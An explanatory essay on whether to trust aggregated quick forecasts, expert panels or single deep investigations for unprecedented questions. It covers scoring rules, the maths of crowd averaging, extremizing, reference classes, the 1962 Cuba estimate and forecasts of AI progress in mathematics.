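# Many quick forecasts or one deep investigation: which to trust on unprecedented questions

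## What is being compared, and how it is scored

Forecasting means stating how likely a future event is, usually as a probability. For many events, forecasters can start from how often the event happened in similar past cases. An insurer, for example, uses the share of houses that burn down in a year to price next year's policies. The past cases a forecaster treats as similar are the *reference class*, and the share of them in which the event happened is the *base rate*. An *unprecedented question* is about an event with no close past cases from which to calculate a base rate, such as the first use of a new kind of weapon.

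People answer unprecedented questions in three main ways. A *quick aggregated forecast* combines many people's forecasts, each made in a few minutes to a few hours, into one number. An *expert panel* is a chosen group of specialists whose judgments an organiser collects by a set procedure, often with discussion. In a *deep report*, one analyst or a small team investigates for weeks to years and presents an explicit argument or model. People disagree about which to trust, and for what purpose.

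### One question, three answers

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved questions the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, and AI had solved none. How likely was AI to solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2030?

One example of a quick aggregated forecast is Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which had forecasts from 17 people by June 2026. The combined forecast had a median of December 2035, with 26.5% of the probability before 2030 and 7.3% after January 2070. The output is this probability distribution. Forecasters didn't have to give reasons, and the page's "key factors" section was empty.

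*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) put a similar question to 339 experts: highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each monthly survey, which held several questions, and the written reasons averaged 92 words. The experts' median answer was 60% by 2040, but a quarter of them said more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. The panel also included *superforecasters*, people certified for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. They took 90 minutes per survey. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the medians for 2030 as 20.4% for the experts and 20.5% for the superforecasters.

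The deep report is *AI in 2030*, about a hundred pages long, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a research group specialising in AI trends. It argues that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that investment, chips, data and electricity can sustain that growth until 2030. It also argues that once AI's performance on a task starts to rise with computing power, it tends to keep rising, so the tests that already show progress indicate the minimum AI will do in 2030. In mathematics, that minimum was a research assistant that could flesh out proof sketches. The method did not cover proving a substantial new theorem unaided, because AI had not yet shown much improvement there. The report gives no probability for a Millennium problem, so a reader who wants one has to assign it; this is called an *imputed probability*.

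Deep reports vary widely in how much work they take. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022), a review of forecasting studies, took 2.1 person-weeks. A commenter in the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that the big AI investigations at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, generally took more than a year each, including a slow final round of expert review.

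### Two things a question can lack

The Millennium question lacks a natural reference class. In an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the panel study, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested a base rate of one solution every 25 years. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prize, about a century each on average. One solution in 25 years implies a roughly 18% chance of another in the next five, while one solution from seven problems, each open for a century, implies about 4% over the same period for the six that remained. Neither count includes a problem solved by a machine. Mayland said he did not know whether AI scores on mathematics tests would make a better reference class.

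The question does have *resolution*, meaning that an observed outcome will settle it under stated rules. For the panel, "solved" means that the Clay Institute has recognised the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The AI's help would count as substantial only if five specialists judged its contribution original, important and probably out of reach without the AI.

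Under those rules, a problem can be solved without the question resolving as "yes". Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Both are Millennium problems, but the two-year rule prevents the Clay Institute from recognising either solution before late 2028, so the panel's question for 2027 will resolve as "no". Mayland had read the rule in 2025 and gave 2% for 2027 because of it, so his score will be excellent for a reason that has little to do with mathematics. Recognition by 2030 is not certain either, since the institute took seven years over the Poincaré conjecture. Metaculus set different criteria, requiring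 an AI "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed publication, so its 26.5% and the panel's 20.4% are answers to slightly different questions.

A question can also have a reference class but never resolve. Economists have many past tax cuts to study, but whether a particular one raised employment depends on what would have happened without it. A commenter on *Research idea*, a forum post about evaluating a standing panel of economists, argues that nearly every interesting question such panels discuss has this problem, because no one can observe the counterfactual and so the answer does not become clear with time.

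There are no earlier cases to help forecast whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and anyone who has to act on the answer must do so decades before a forecast could be scored. Other questions have both a usable record and an early resolution date. For example, the panel had to forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2027 and 2030. The organisers supplied a baseline of 0.27% for late 2024. Mayland looked at how earlier technologies had spread and assumed the share would double every year, which gave him 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, so a usable record does not guarantee agreement, but it does give both sides evidence to argue from. Company data should settle the question within a few years.

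The two problems need different remedies, because the lack of a reference class makes a forecast hard to make, while the lack of a resolution makes it hard to check. A method's excellent record on questions that resolve may or may not carry over to questions that don't.

### How many people, and how much work from each

Headcount and depth are separate choices, and they give four combinations.

The 17 forecasters on Metaculus and the expert panel both belong to the category of many people doing little work each. For the panel, 44 minutes over a whole survey leaves only minutes per question. The panel differs from the Metaculus crowd in who is in it and how the organisers collect the answers, but hardly in the time each person spends.

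*One person, little work.* At the start of 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, remarked that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland called this the biggest influence on his forecast of 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. Hassabis had inside knowledge, but he offered a remark rather than an investigation, and outsiders could not inspect any argument behind it.

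The deep investigation is a long report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Carlsmith broke the case into premises and gave his own probabilities.

It is rare and expensive to have many people each do a lot of work on a question. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes one case, in which the company Good Judgment had superforecasters review that report, write individual assessments and give their own probabilities. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the work, which also covered forecasts about when advanced AI would arrive and whether it would cause extinction.

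Real projects mix these approaches. Four people wrote the content of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues' scenario of rapid AI progress, but they drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people and on forecasts from an outside firm.

Studies that compare formats usually change headcount and depth together, in large part because of cost. If all 339 panelists work at the median pace, one survey takes about 250 hours, or six working weeks for a single analyst. Having each of them write a year-long report would take 339 years of labour. So a typical study compares a large, quick crowd with a lone analyst or small office that has worked for longer.

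Other things change along with those two. Technicalities and Yagudin looked for studies that compared skilled generalist forecasters with experts and found few. In several, the experts had aims besides accuracy, or there were too few of them to produce a good combined forecast. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and it found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters. So when a crowd beats an analyst, the cause might be the kind of people in it, their number, or the averaging, which cancels some of the errors they don't share. If someone had to convert the analyst's prose into numbers, that conversion might also be the cause.

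### Scoring a forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | −6.9 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −4.6 |
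| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | −3.9 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −1.4 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The errors are squared so that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. If the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1−*p*)² + (1−*q*)*p*², which equals *q*(1−*q*) + (*p*−*q*)². The second term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the expected score is lowest there. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*, and Murphy and colleagues tie their panelists' pay to such rules.

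The first term, *q*(1−*q*), is beyond the forecaster's control. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.02 for an event with a 2% chance, so Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. Technicalities and Yagudin applied the formula in reverse to one prediction market's average score and found that a typical price there must have been below 4% or above 96%. They suspected that the questions had been easy or the traders partly lucky.

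*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often events given those probabilities happen. If a forecaster says 20% on fifty occasions, about ten of the events should happen. Good calibration is not enough by itself, because someone who quotes the base rate every time may be perfectly calibrated and still never pick out the case that will be different.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between probabilities near 0% or near 100%. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ in score by at most about 0.02, yet a government preparing for a catastrophe would treat them very differently. *Log odds*, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*), show the difference more clearly. The step from 0.1% to 1% is 2.3 units, slightly more than the step from 50% to 90%.

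### Why one outcome says little

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and another gives it 20%. If the event does not happen, they score 0.0004 and 0.04, so the 2% forecaster gets the better score. But if 20% was exactly right, the event fails to happen four times in five, and each time the worse forecaster gets the better score. If one of the two forecasts is correct and both were equally likely to be correct beforehand, a non-event raises the probability that it was the 2% forecast from 50% to only about 55%.

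If the event happens, it gives stronger evidence. The 2% forecast then scores 0.96 and the 20% forecast 0.64, and the odds move to ten to one in favour of the 20%. This is evidence about two forecasts on one question, and much weaker evidence about the methods that produced them. To expect odds of twenty to one between these forecasters, we would need about ten independent questions of the same kind if 20% is right, and about twenty if 2% is right. Distinguishing forecasters who differ by less takes far more questions. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems*, identifying elite forecasters involves thousands of people, hundreds of questions and several years. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* likewise estimated skill from the track records of two tournament seasons.

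The Millennium problems are weak evidence that a single quick guess beats a crowd. Hassabis's remark pointed to the middle of 2026, and the Navier–Stokes solution came that September, though from a rival company. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that just before the proof appeared, Metaculus forecasters still expected one around 2035. He adds that many of them do not keep their entries up to date, so their real expectation was somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. However, executives make many predictions, and people remember the ones that came true. Events that a well-calibrated panel rates at 20% should also happen one time in five.

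Several mathematical results from one autumn also don't count as several independent tests, because the same advance in AI lies behind them. Traders treated the results as connected too. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the market price on someone resolving P versus NP (another Millennium problem) before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50% within about a week.

### Three yardsticks

*Accuracy* is what the scores above measure, wherever a question resolves. Where it doesn't, researchers have to find substitutes.

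The *quality of concepts and arguments* is a separate matter. Good work defines its question so that readers understand it the same way, names the mechanism that would bring the event about, and states its premises so that critics can challenge each one. Carlsmith's report stated its premises clearly enough for outside reviewers to assign their own probabilities to them. A crowd can fail badly on these criteria and still produce a tidy median. Murphy and colleagues had to drop one question about the use of AI in school lessons because so many participants misread it, and Mayland warns that a loose definition can leave "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

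*Use to a decision* depends on whether the answer arrives in time, bears on something the decision-maker controls, and could change the choice. For example, a mathematics institute in late 2025 might have been deciding whether to train its staff to write proofs that a computer can check. The panel's forecast of 20.4% by 2030 would have helped it judge roughly how seriously to take the prospect of a breakthrough, but not what to do about it. Epoch AI warned in its report that mathematicians would need more machine-checkable proofs to keep up with a large volume of AI-generated results. A year later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. The report gets no credit for accuracy on the Millennium question because it gave no probability to score, but the institute might well have found it more useful than the panel's forecast.

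## The case for averaging many quick judgments

The best-known evidence for averaging comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. Some were butchers and farmers, and others had little to go on. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the median of the 787 legible guesses was 1,207 lb. The dressed ox weighed 1,198 lb. Galton thought the result "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than people might have expected.

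The crowd did even better than Galton knew. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) found copying errors in the archive. The ox weighed 1,197 lb, the same as the mean guess, and the median guess was actually 1,208 lb. James Surowiecki opened *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) with the story and called the crowd's judgment "essentially perfect" without knowing the correct weight.

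*Crowd Prediction Systems* sets out two reasons that advocates of crowds give for such results. People hold different information, and pooling their judgments combines it. Each judgment also contains *individual noise*, error that differs from person to person, so one forecaster's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Satopää (2024) writes in *Combining Probability Predictions* that for numerical estimates, such as a weight or a growth rate, the combination is typically more accurate than any of the individual forecasts.

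### How well single experts do

The case for crowds also rests on doubts about how well individual experts forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly twenty years recording how well they predict political and economic events and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited about 280 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. For each question, they rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher.

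The experts made some 28,000 predictions. (WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the number above 82,000, probably because it counts all three ratings.) Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well they gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't.

Dan Gardner and Tetlock summarise the results in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. The better experts differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications, ideology or access to classified information. *Hedgehogs*, who applied one big theory to many subjects and often called things certain or impossible, did worse than random guessing.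 *Foxes*, who drew on many theories and often changed direction while explaining a forecast, beat random guessing and sometimes beat the simple rules, though not by much.

Random guessing was harder to beat than it sounds, because Tetlock had already narrowed each question to three plausible outcomes. His experts would have beaten it easily on questions with obvious answers. They also gave about a hundred predictions each, in isolation, and did not have to write a report supporting any of them. The study is therefore good evidence against taking an expert's word for something, but only indirect evidence against a year of investigation. It applies most directly to a report that follows one theory to a confident conclusion, since hedgehogs reason this way. The statistical models that outperformed the experts need past cases to learn from, so they help little with an unprecedented question.

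Gardner and Tetlock argue more broadly that knowledge has diminishing marginal predictive returns. In politics and economics, they say, extra knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*, and a doctorate or a professorship adds almost nothing. If that is right, a few hours of work capture most of what anyone can know about a question, and a sponsor should spend the rest of the budget on more people. They also admire weather forecasters, who are well calibrated because they make explicit predictions and soon learn the outcome. Someone who answers hundreds of short questions gets that kind of feedback, which is rare for someone who writes one long report a year.

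Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, also a psychologist, then led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit the win to finding talented forecasters, training them in probability, putting them in teams, grouping the best into elite teams, and combining the forecasts with new algorithms. This position is more demanding than Surowiecki's because it requires a selected and trained crowd. Advocates can also cite a trial in which an intelligence prediction market outscored written intelligence reports.

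### What averaging removes

Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity whose true value is *t*, and person *i* answers *t* + *b* + *eᵢ*. The symbols mean the following:

- *b* is the *shared bias*, an error in the same direction across the whole group.
- *eᵢ* is the person's individual noise, which has an average of zero and a variance of σ².
- ρ is the correlation between any two people's noise. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

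The error of the group's average is *b* plus the average of the *n* noise terms. Its expected square is *b*² plus the variance of that average, because the cross term has an expected value of zero. To get the variance, add up *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n*−1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by *n*². The result is:

**expected squared error = *b*² + σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/*n*)**

Ueda and Nakano published a more general version in 1996, according to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025).

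Only the term divided by *n* shrinks as more people guess. The guesses of the ox's weight had a standard deviation of 61.9 lb, so with independent errors and no shared bias, the mean of 787 guesses should miss by about 61.9/√787, or 2.2 lb. It was slightly lucky that the mean was exactly right, since we would expect it only to be close.

The first few forecasts provide most of the gain from averaging. Averaging ten people's forecasts removes 90% of the noise variance if their errors are independent, so adding more people can remove only the remaining 10%. Experiments show a similar pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* describes a guessing study in which going from one person to ten removed about 90% of the crowd's error. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within* fits the error in two experiments to a curve *a*/*t* + *b*, where *t* is the number of estimates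 and *b* is the bias that remains after averaging.

This helps to explain why elite crowds beat ordinary crowds three times their size in the tournament's final season, as *Crowd Prediction Systems* reports. Tripling a crowd that is already reasonably large adds little accuracy, whereas better forecasters' estimates have less noise and perhaps less bias.

Correlation limits the gain further. A crowd of *n* people whose noise has correlation ρ is equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n*−1)ρ) independent people. At ρ = 0.2, thirty forecasters are equivalent to 4.4 independent ones, and no crowd is equivalent to more than five. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to biases that vary from person to person. Twelve evaluators whose similar training gives their biases a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators. Averaging still reduces their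 independent noise to 0.29 of one person's, so the panel grows more confident while staying almost as biased as any of its members.

For the same reason, a weaker forecaster can improve a pool if its errors differ from those of the other forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was slightly less accurate than a prediction market's consensus. An average of the two was more accurate than the market alone.

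An organiser can't estimate the shared bias *b* from the forecasts. The spread among them estimates σ²(1−ρ), which doesn't depend on *b* and shrinks as ρ rises. If thirty people all answer between 4% and 6%, they may know a lot or have read the same article.

### Thirty forecasters against one analyst

We can compare a crowd with an analyst by putting illustrative numbers into the formula, with errors measured in log odds. The thirty quick forecasters have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a typical one is off by a factor of about 4.5 in the odds. The analyst's long investigation has reduced the noise to a standard deviation of 0.8, and the analyst has a bias of 0.3.

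| | Bias squared | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 quick forecasters | *b*² | 1.5²/30 = 0.075 | *b*² + 0.075 |
| One analyst | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.73 |

The crowd's average has a lower expected squared error than the analyst's forecast as long as *b*² is below 0.655. This corresponds to a shared bias below about 0.81, or a factor of 2.25 in the odds. For example, if the right answer is 10%, a crowd centred on 20% would still be about as accurate as the analyst. A single quick forecaster would have an expected squared error of at least 2.25, three times the analyst's, but the average of just four unbiased ones would be more accurate than the analyst.

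Removing the analyst's bias altogether only lowers the crowd's break-even bias from 0.81 to 0.75. The analyst's noise matters far more. If the investigation reduces that noise to 0.3, the crowd's shared bias has to stay below 0.32 (a factor of 1.4).

The break-even bias also depends heavily on the assumption that forecasters' noise is independent. It drops to 0.47 at a correlation of 0.2 between forecasters and to almost zero at 0.3, where the crowd has to be free of shared bias just to tie. Adding people would barely help, because a crowd of 300 at that correlation has nearly the same error as a crowd of 30.

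### Which average to take

There are three common rules for combining a pool of probabilities. The mean adds them up and divides by their number. The median takes the middle one. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1−*p*), multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the log odds, the rule the worked case assumed.

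| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 20% | 8.7% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 20% | 8.3% | 5% | 1.1% |

In the second row, one forecaster has gone from 1% to 0.01%. The mean barely moves and the median doesn't change, but the geometric pool falls by more than three-quarters. The forecaster deserves that much influence if they have seen decisive evidence, but not if they are just careless with tiny numbers.

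Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that random error pushes the mean forecast towards 50%, because the probability scale is compressed at both ends. For a rare event, a forecaster who should say 1% can err upwards by many points but downwards by at most one. If unbiased forecasts are centred on 1% with the noise of 1.5 from the worked case, their mean will be about 2.6%, while their median will stay near 1%.

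The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* still defends the mean. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to the other two. The geometric pool gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%, while the mean gives each a third. The essay also argues that the mean is right when one of several models is roughly correct and nobody knows which. Commenters reply that the median and the average of log odds have consistently beaten the mean on Metaculus questions. One adds that the mean is absurd if nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person says one in ten, because it comes to about one in a hundred.

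The essay's argument for the mean is most convincing when people disagree because they have chosen different models or reference classes, as they often do on unprecedented questions. The Metaculus record favours the other two rules, but it comes from questions that resolved. When the rules give very different answers, as in the second row of the table, an organiser should publish the individual forecasts, because they are more informative than any single pooled number.

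### Pushing the average outwards

Many forecasting teams then *extremize* the pooled probability *p*, which means moving it away from 50%. A common formula is *p*ᵃ/(*p*ᵃ + (1−*p*)ᵃ), with *a* greater than 1. This multiplies the log odds by *a*. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* traces the formula to Karmarkar (1978) and notes that it leaves 0%, 50% and 100% unchanged.

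Moving the average forecast further from 50% can be justified when forecasters have different evidence. If every forecaster says 60% and each has different evidence, someone who knew all the evidence could be much more confident than 60%. Baron and colleagues argue that individual forecasters allow for their own ignorance but cannot allow for what the others know. If two people start at 50%, find independent evidence and both arrive at 70%, each has evidence that multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together the evidence gives odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, which is what the formula gives with *a* = 2. If both had read the same evidence, the right answer would still be 70%, and *a* should be 1.

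Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a method of this kind on more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. It beat several widely used ways of pooling forecasts. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for one type of pool, a small push outwards (extremizing) is more likely to help than to harm, but that extremizing will not always help.

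The formula can go badly wrong on rare events. With *a* = 2.5, it raises 70% to 89%, a moderate change, but it cuts 5% to 0.06%, which is a drop from one in 20 to about one in 1,600.

The adjustment may be in the wrong direction as well as the wrong size. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that how extreme a forecast is depends on its distance from the base rate, not from 50%. If it rains in Phoenix on 10% of days, a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%, although it is closer to 50%. Suppose an event has a base rate of 1%, and two forecasters with independent evidence both go up to 5%. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.2, so together they imply a probability of 22%. The standard formula would turn their shared forecast of 5% into 0.06%. Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that when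 forecasters share much of their information, the best combined forecast moves less far from the base rate, and is sometimes closer to it than the plain average is.

The damage would be hard to see in tournament data. The organisers of the 2011–2015 tournament chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Even on rarer events, the mistake would barely change the Brier score. If the right probability is 5% and a team reports 0.06%, its expected score worsens by only 0.0024. If the right probability is 89% and the team leaves its forecast at 70%, its expected score worsens by about 0.036, fifteen times as much. A team that tunes *a* for the best average score will therefore choose a value that suits questions with middling probabilities, and may never notice the damage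 to its forecasts of rare events.

Extremizing is also harder to justify on an unprecedented question, because there is no agreed base rate to move the pooled forecast away from. The standard formula in effect assumes that the forecasters started at 50%, which is a strange starting point for something that has never happened. Anyone pooling forecasts of a new kind of catastrophe should report the unextremized result, or at least show both numbers.

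### When everyone uses the same wrong precedent

The main objection to crowds is that averaging doesn't remove bias people share, and new kinds of questions are likely to produce a lot of shared bias. People with little time use the nearest precedent, often the same one. Galton suspected something similar even in the guesses of the ox's weight, which spread out further below the median than above it. He thought one cause might be that the visitors had used only a few different methods or formulas.

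The choice of precedent can easily outweigh the crowd's advantage. The two base rates for the Millennium problems implied probabilities of 18% and 4%. These are 1.7 apart in log odds, twice the bias at which the thirty forecasters lose to the analyst. If most of the forecasters use the wrong base rate, recruiting more people who reason the same way will not help. Critics suspect this is why crowds have underestimated progress in AI.

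Gardner and Tetlock favor averaging, but one of their examples counts against it. By the middle of 2011, the year's three biggest events had been the Arab uprisings, the earthquake and tsunami in Japan, and the killing of Osama bin Laden. They knew of no published forecast for the year that had predicted any of these, and no average of those forecasts would have done so either. Analysts had often said that Tunisia and Egypt were ripe for unrest, but the same pressures had existed for years without bringing down a government, and that was the precedent people had. The example is weaker evidence against averaging than it looks, because a list of predictions for the coming year leaves out anything the writer considers only 5% likely. Probabilities would have shown whether the forecasters had dismissed the uprisings.

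Advocates of crowds reply that analysts have biases too, and nobody averages them out. Analysts also choose precedents, and they grow attached to the one they have spent a year on. If the analyst and the crowd have the same bias, it adds the same amount to both errors, and the crowd is more accurate because it has less noise (0.075 against the analyst's 0.64 in the worked case). Analysts can't match a crowd by averaging repeated estimates of their own. In the guessing study described by Astral Codex Ten, averaging any number of guesses from one person worked about as well as averaging one guess each from two people.

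Biases that differ from analyst to analyst act as noise, which averaging several independent reports would reduce, but sponsors seldom pay for more than one. With a single report, the objection to crowds succeeds only if the analyst is less biased than the crowd by enough to make up for the extra noise. So a defender of deep reports has to show that months of work correct the errors that quick forecasters share, such as a bad choice of reference class. Tetlock's hedgehogs are a reason to doubt that they do, but he never gave them months to work on a single question.

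## The case for one deep investigation, and how such reports have fared

People who favour deep reports argue that a crowd of quick forecasters is weak when its members rely on the same ill-fitting precedent. Where no precedent fits, they argue, someone has to spend more than ten minutes working out what would cause the event, what could block it and how fast the causes are developing.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, asked *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, how he had foreseen several developments in AI as early as 2021. Kokotajlo said he started from existing technology and kept looking for the obvious next step. Developers with a model that predicts text can train it to write text as a chatbot, then let it write notes to itself before it answers, and later have several chatbots check one another's work. No base rate would have produced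 that sequence. Kokotajlo also encourages everyone to make short numerical forecasts alongside this kind of reasoning.

### Inside and outside views

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, makes the best-known argument against this way of forecasting. A forecaster who takes the *inside view* reasons from the details of the case, such as the plan and the obstacles. One who takes the *outside view* ignores most of those details and starts from the base rate for a reference class of similar cases.

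Their main example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' estimates of how much longer they would need ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. This team took eight years. The expert had known the base rate but had not used it in his own first estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

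The story weakens the case for deep reports, because what an analyst learns over a year is mostly inside-view detail. But the team had a good reference class, which anyone facing an unprecedented question lacks.

People then argue about which reference class to use. Kokotajlo told Collier that many economists rule out economic growth above 10% a year because it has never happened. He preferred to extrapolate the trend in the growth rate, which has risen over the centuries, and pointed out that rabbits and grass reproduce in weeks. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution.

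Both take an outside view but use different reference classes, and they can't use statistics to determine which class is right. To choose, they would have to discuss what causes growth and whether AI would change it, which means taking the inside view. A quick forecaster makes the same choice, often without noticing. Someone writing a deep report has room to defend the choice so that critics can challenge it, but can also pick whichever class gives the answer they already favour.

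### Cuba, September 1962

A long official investigation can also rest on a precedent. In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms shipments to Cuba. On 19 September the heads of the US intelligence agencies approved a secret assessment of what the Soviets intended. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA board responsible for it, reprinted and defended its conclusions in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). The board believed the weapons were there to protect Fidel Castro's government. It recognised that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but judged that such a move "would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

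The estimate was thorough, though many more people worked on it than on a typical deep report. Kent counts at least eight stages, from research and drafting to reviews between agencies. The board had almost no direct evidence about strategic missiles. Observers in Cuba sent more than a thousand reports in the six months to mid-October, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that might have referred to such weapons. Kent thought two or three of those at most should have made analysts stop and think, and none of them had arrived by 19 September.

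Without direct evidence, the board looked at how the Soviets had behaved in earlier crises. They had always been cautious, and Kent writes that the pattern "shouted out its negative". The board was taking an outside view, with Soviet conduct in the Cold War as the reference class and a base rate of zero for a gamble this large.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his analysts. He was on his honeymoon in France while they finished the estimate, so he cabled his objections. He had noticed the Soviets installing advanced anti-aircraft missiles, and he reasoned that they would do so only to protect something valuable. Officials already knew that these weapons could keep American spy planes away. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, which summarises the estimate, mentions that the top level of government realised the Soviets could hide developments once the missiles were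 working.

McCone was asking what the equipment was for, and Kent's board came close to reasoning the same way. It had concluded that the Soviets wanted to deter an American attack on Cuba, but Kent admits that it did not go on to argue that long-range missiles might deter one even better.

Kent's defence is that no method could have reliably predicted this decision. He says the board was right about how the Americans would react and the Soviets were wrong, so the analysts had failed to predict someone else's mistake. He also rejects two safer ways to write an estimate. Analysts could list everything the Soviets might do, but officials can't plan with such a list. They could always predict the worst, but their readers would then either stop listening or panic.

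The CIA's own *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* is less forgiving, calling the episode "one of the greatest estimative blunders" in American intelligence. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, observes that Kent described many of the mental traps that catch analysts, and concludes that being aware of them is not enough.

Kent is right that a single surprise isn't enough to reject a method. The board gave no probability, but if its wording meant 10% and McCone would have said 60%, the discovery of the missiles favours McCone by six to one on this one question. People remember this hunch of McCone's because it was correct. But Kent's point about the Soviet mistake is a poor excuse, because the board had to predict what the Soviets would do, and governments that take enormous risks have often misjudged those risks.

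The case supports both sides of the dispute about deep reports. An argument about mechanism did better than a precedent, but the argument came from one man's quick reasoning, while the long investigation relied on the precedent. Months of work help with an unprecedented question only if the analyst spends them studying the mechanism.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story of how AI would develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote each year as a plausible continuation of the one before. In 2025 a reader extracted and graded the predictions for the first three years.

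| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The share that was fully correct fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as expected when each year builds on the guesses for the year before.

Collier's review with Kokotajlo goes up to early 2026. Kokotajlo had predicted that AI revenue would be high enough in 2023 to recoup the cost of training the models. He foresaw American restrictions on selling chips to China, but he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. For 2025, he correctly predicted that developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering. He also expected 2026 to be the year of the AI assistant. He thinks he was partly lucky to get the exact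 years right.

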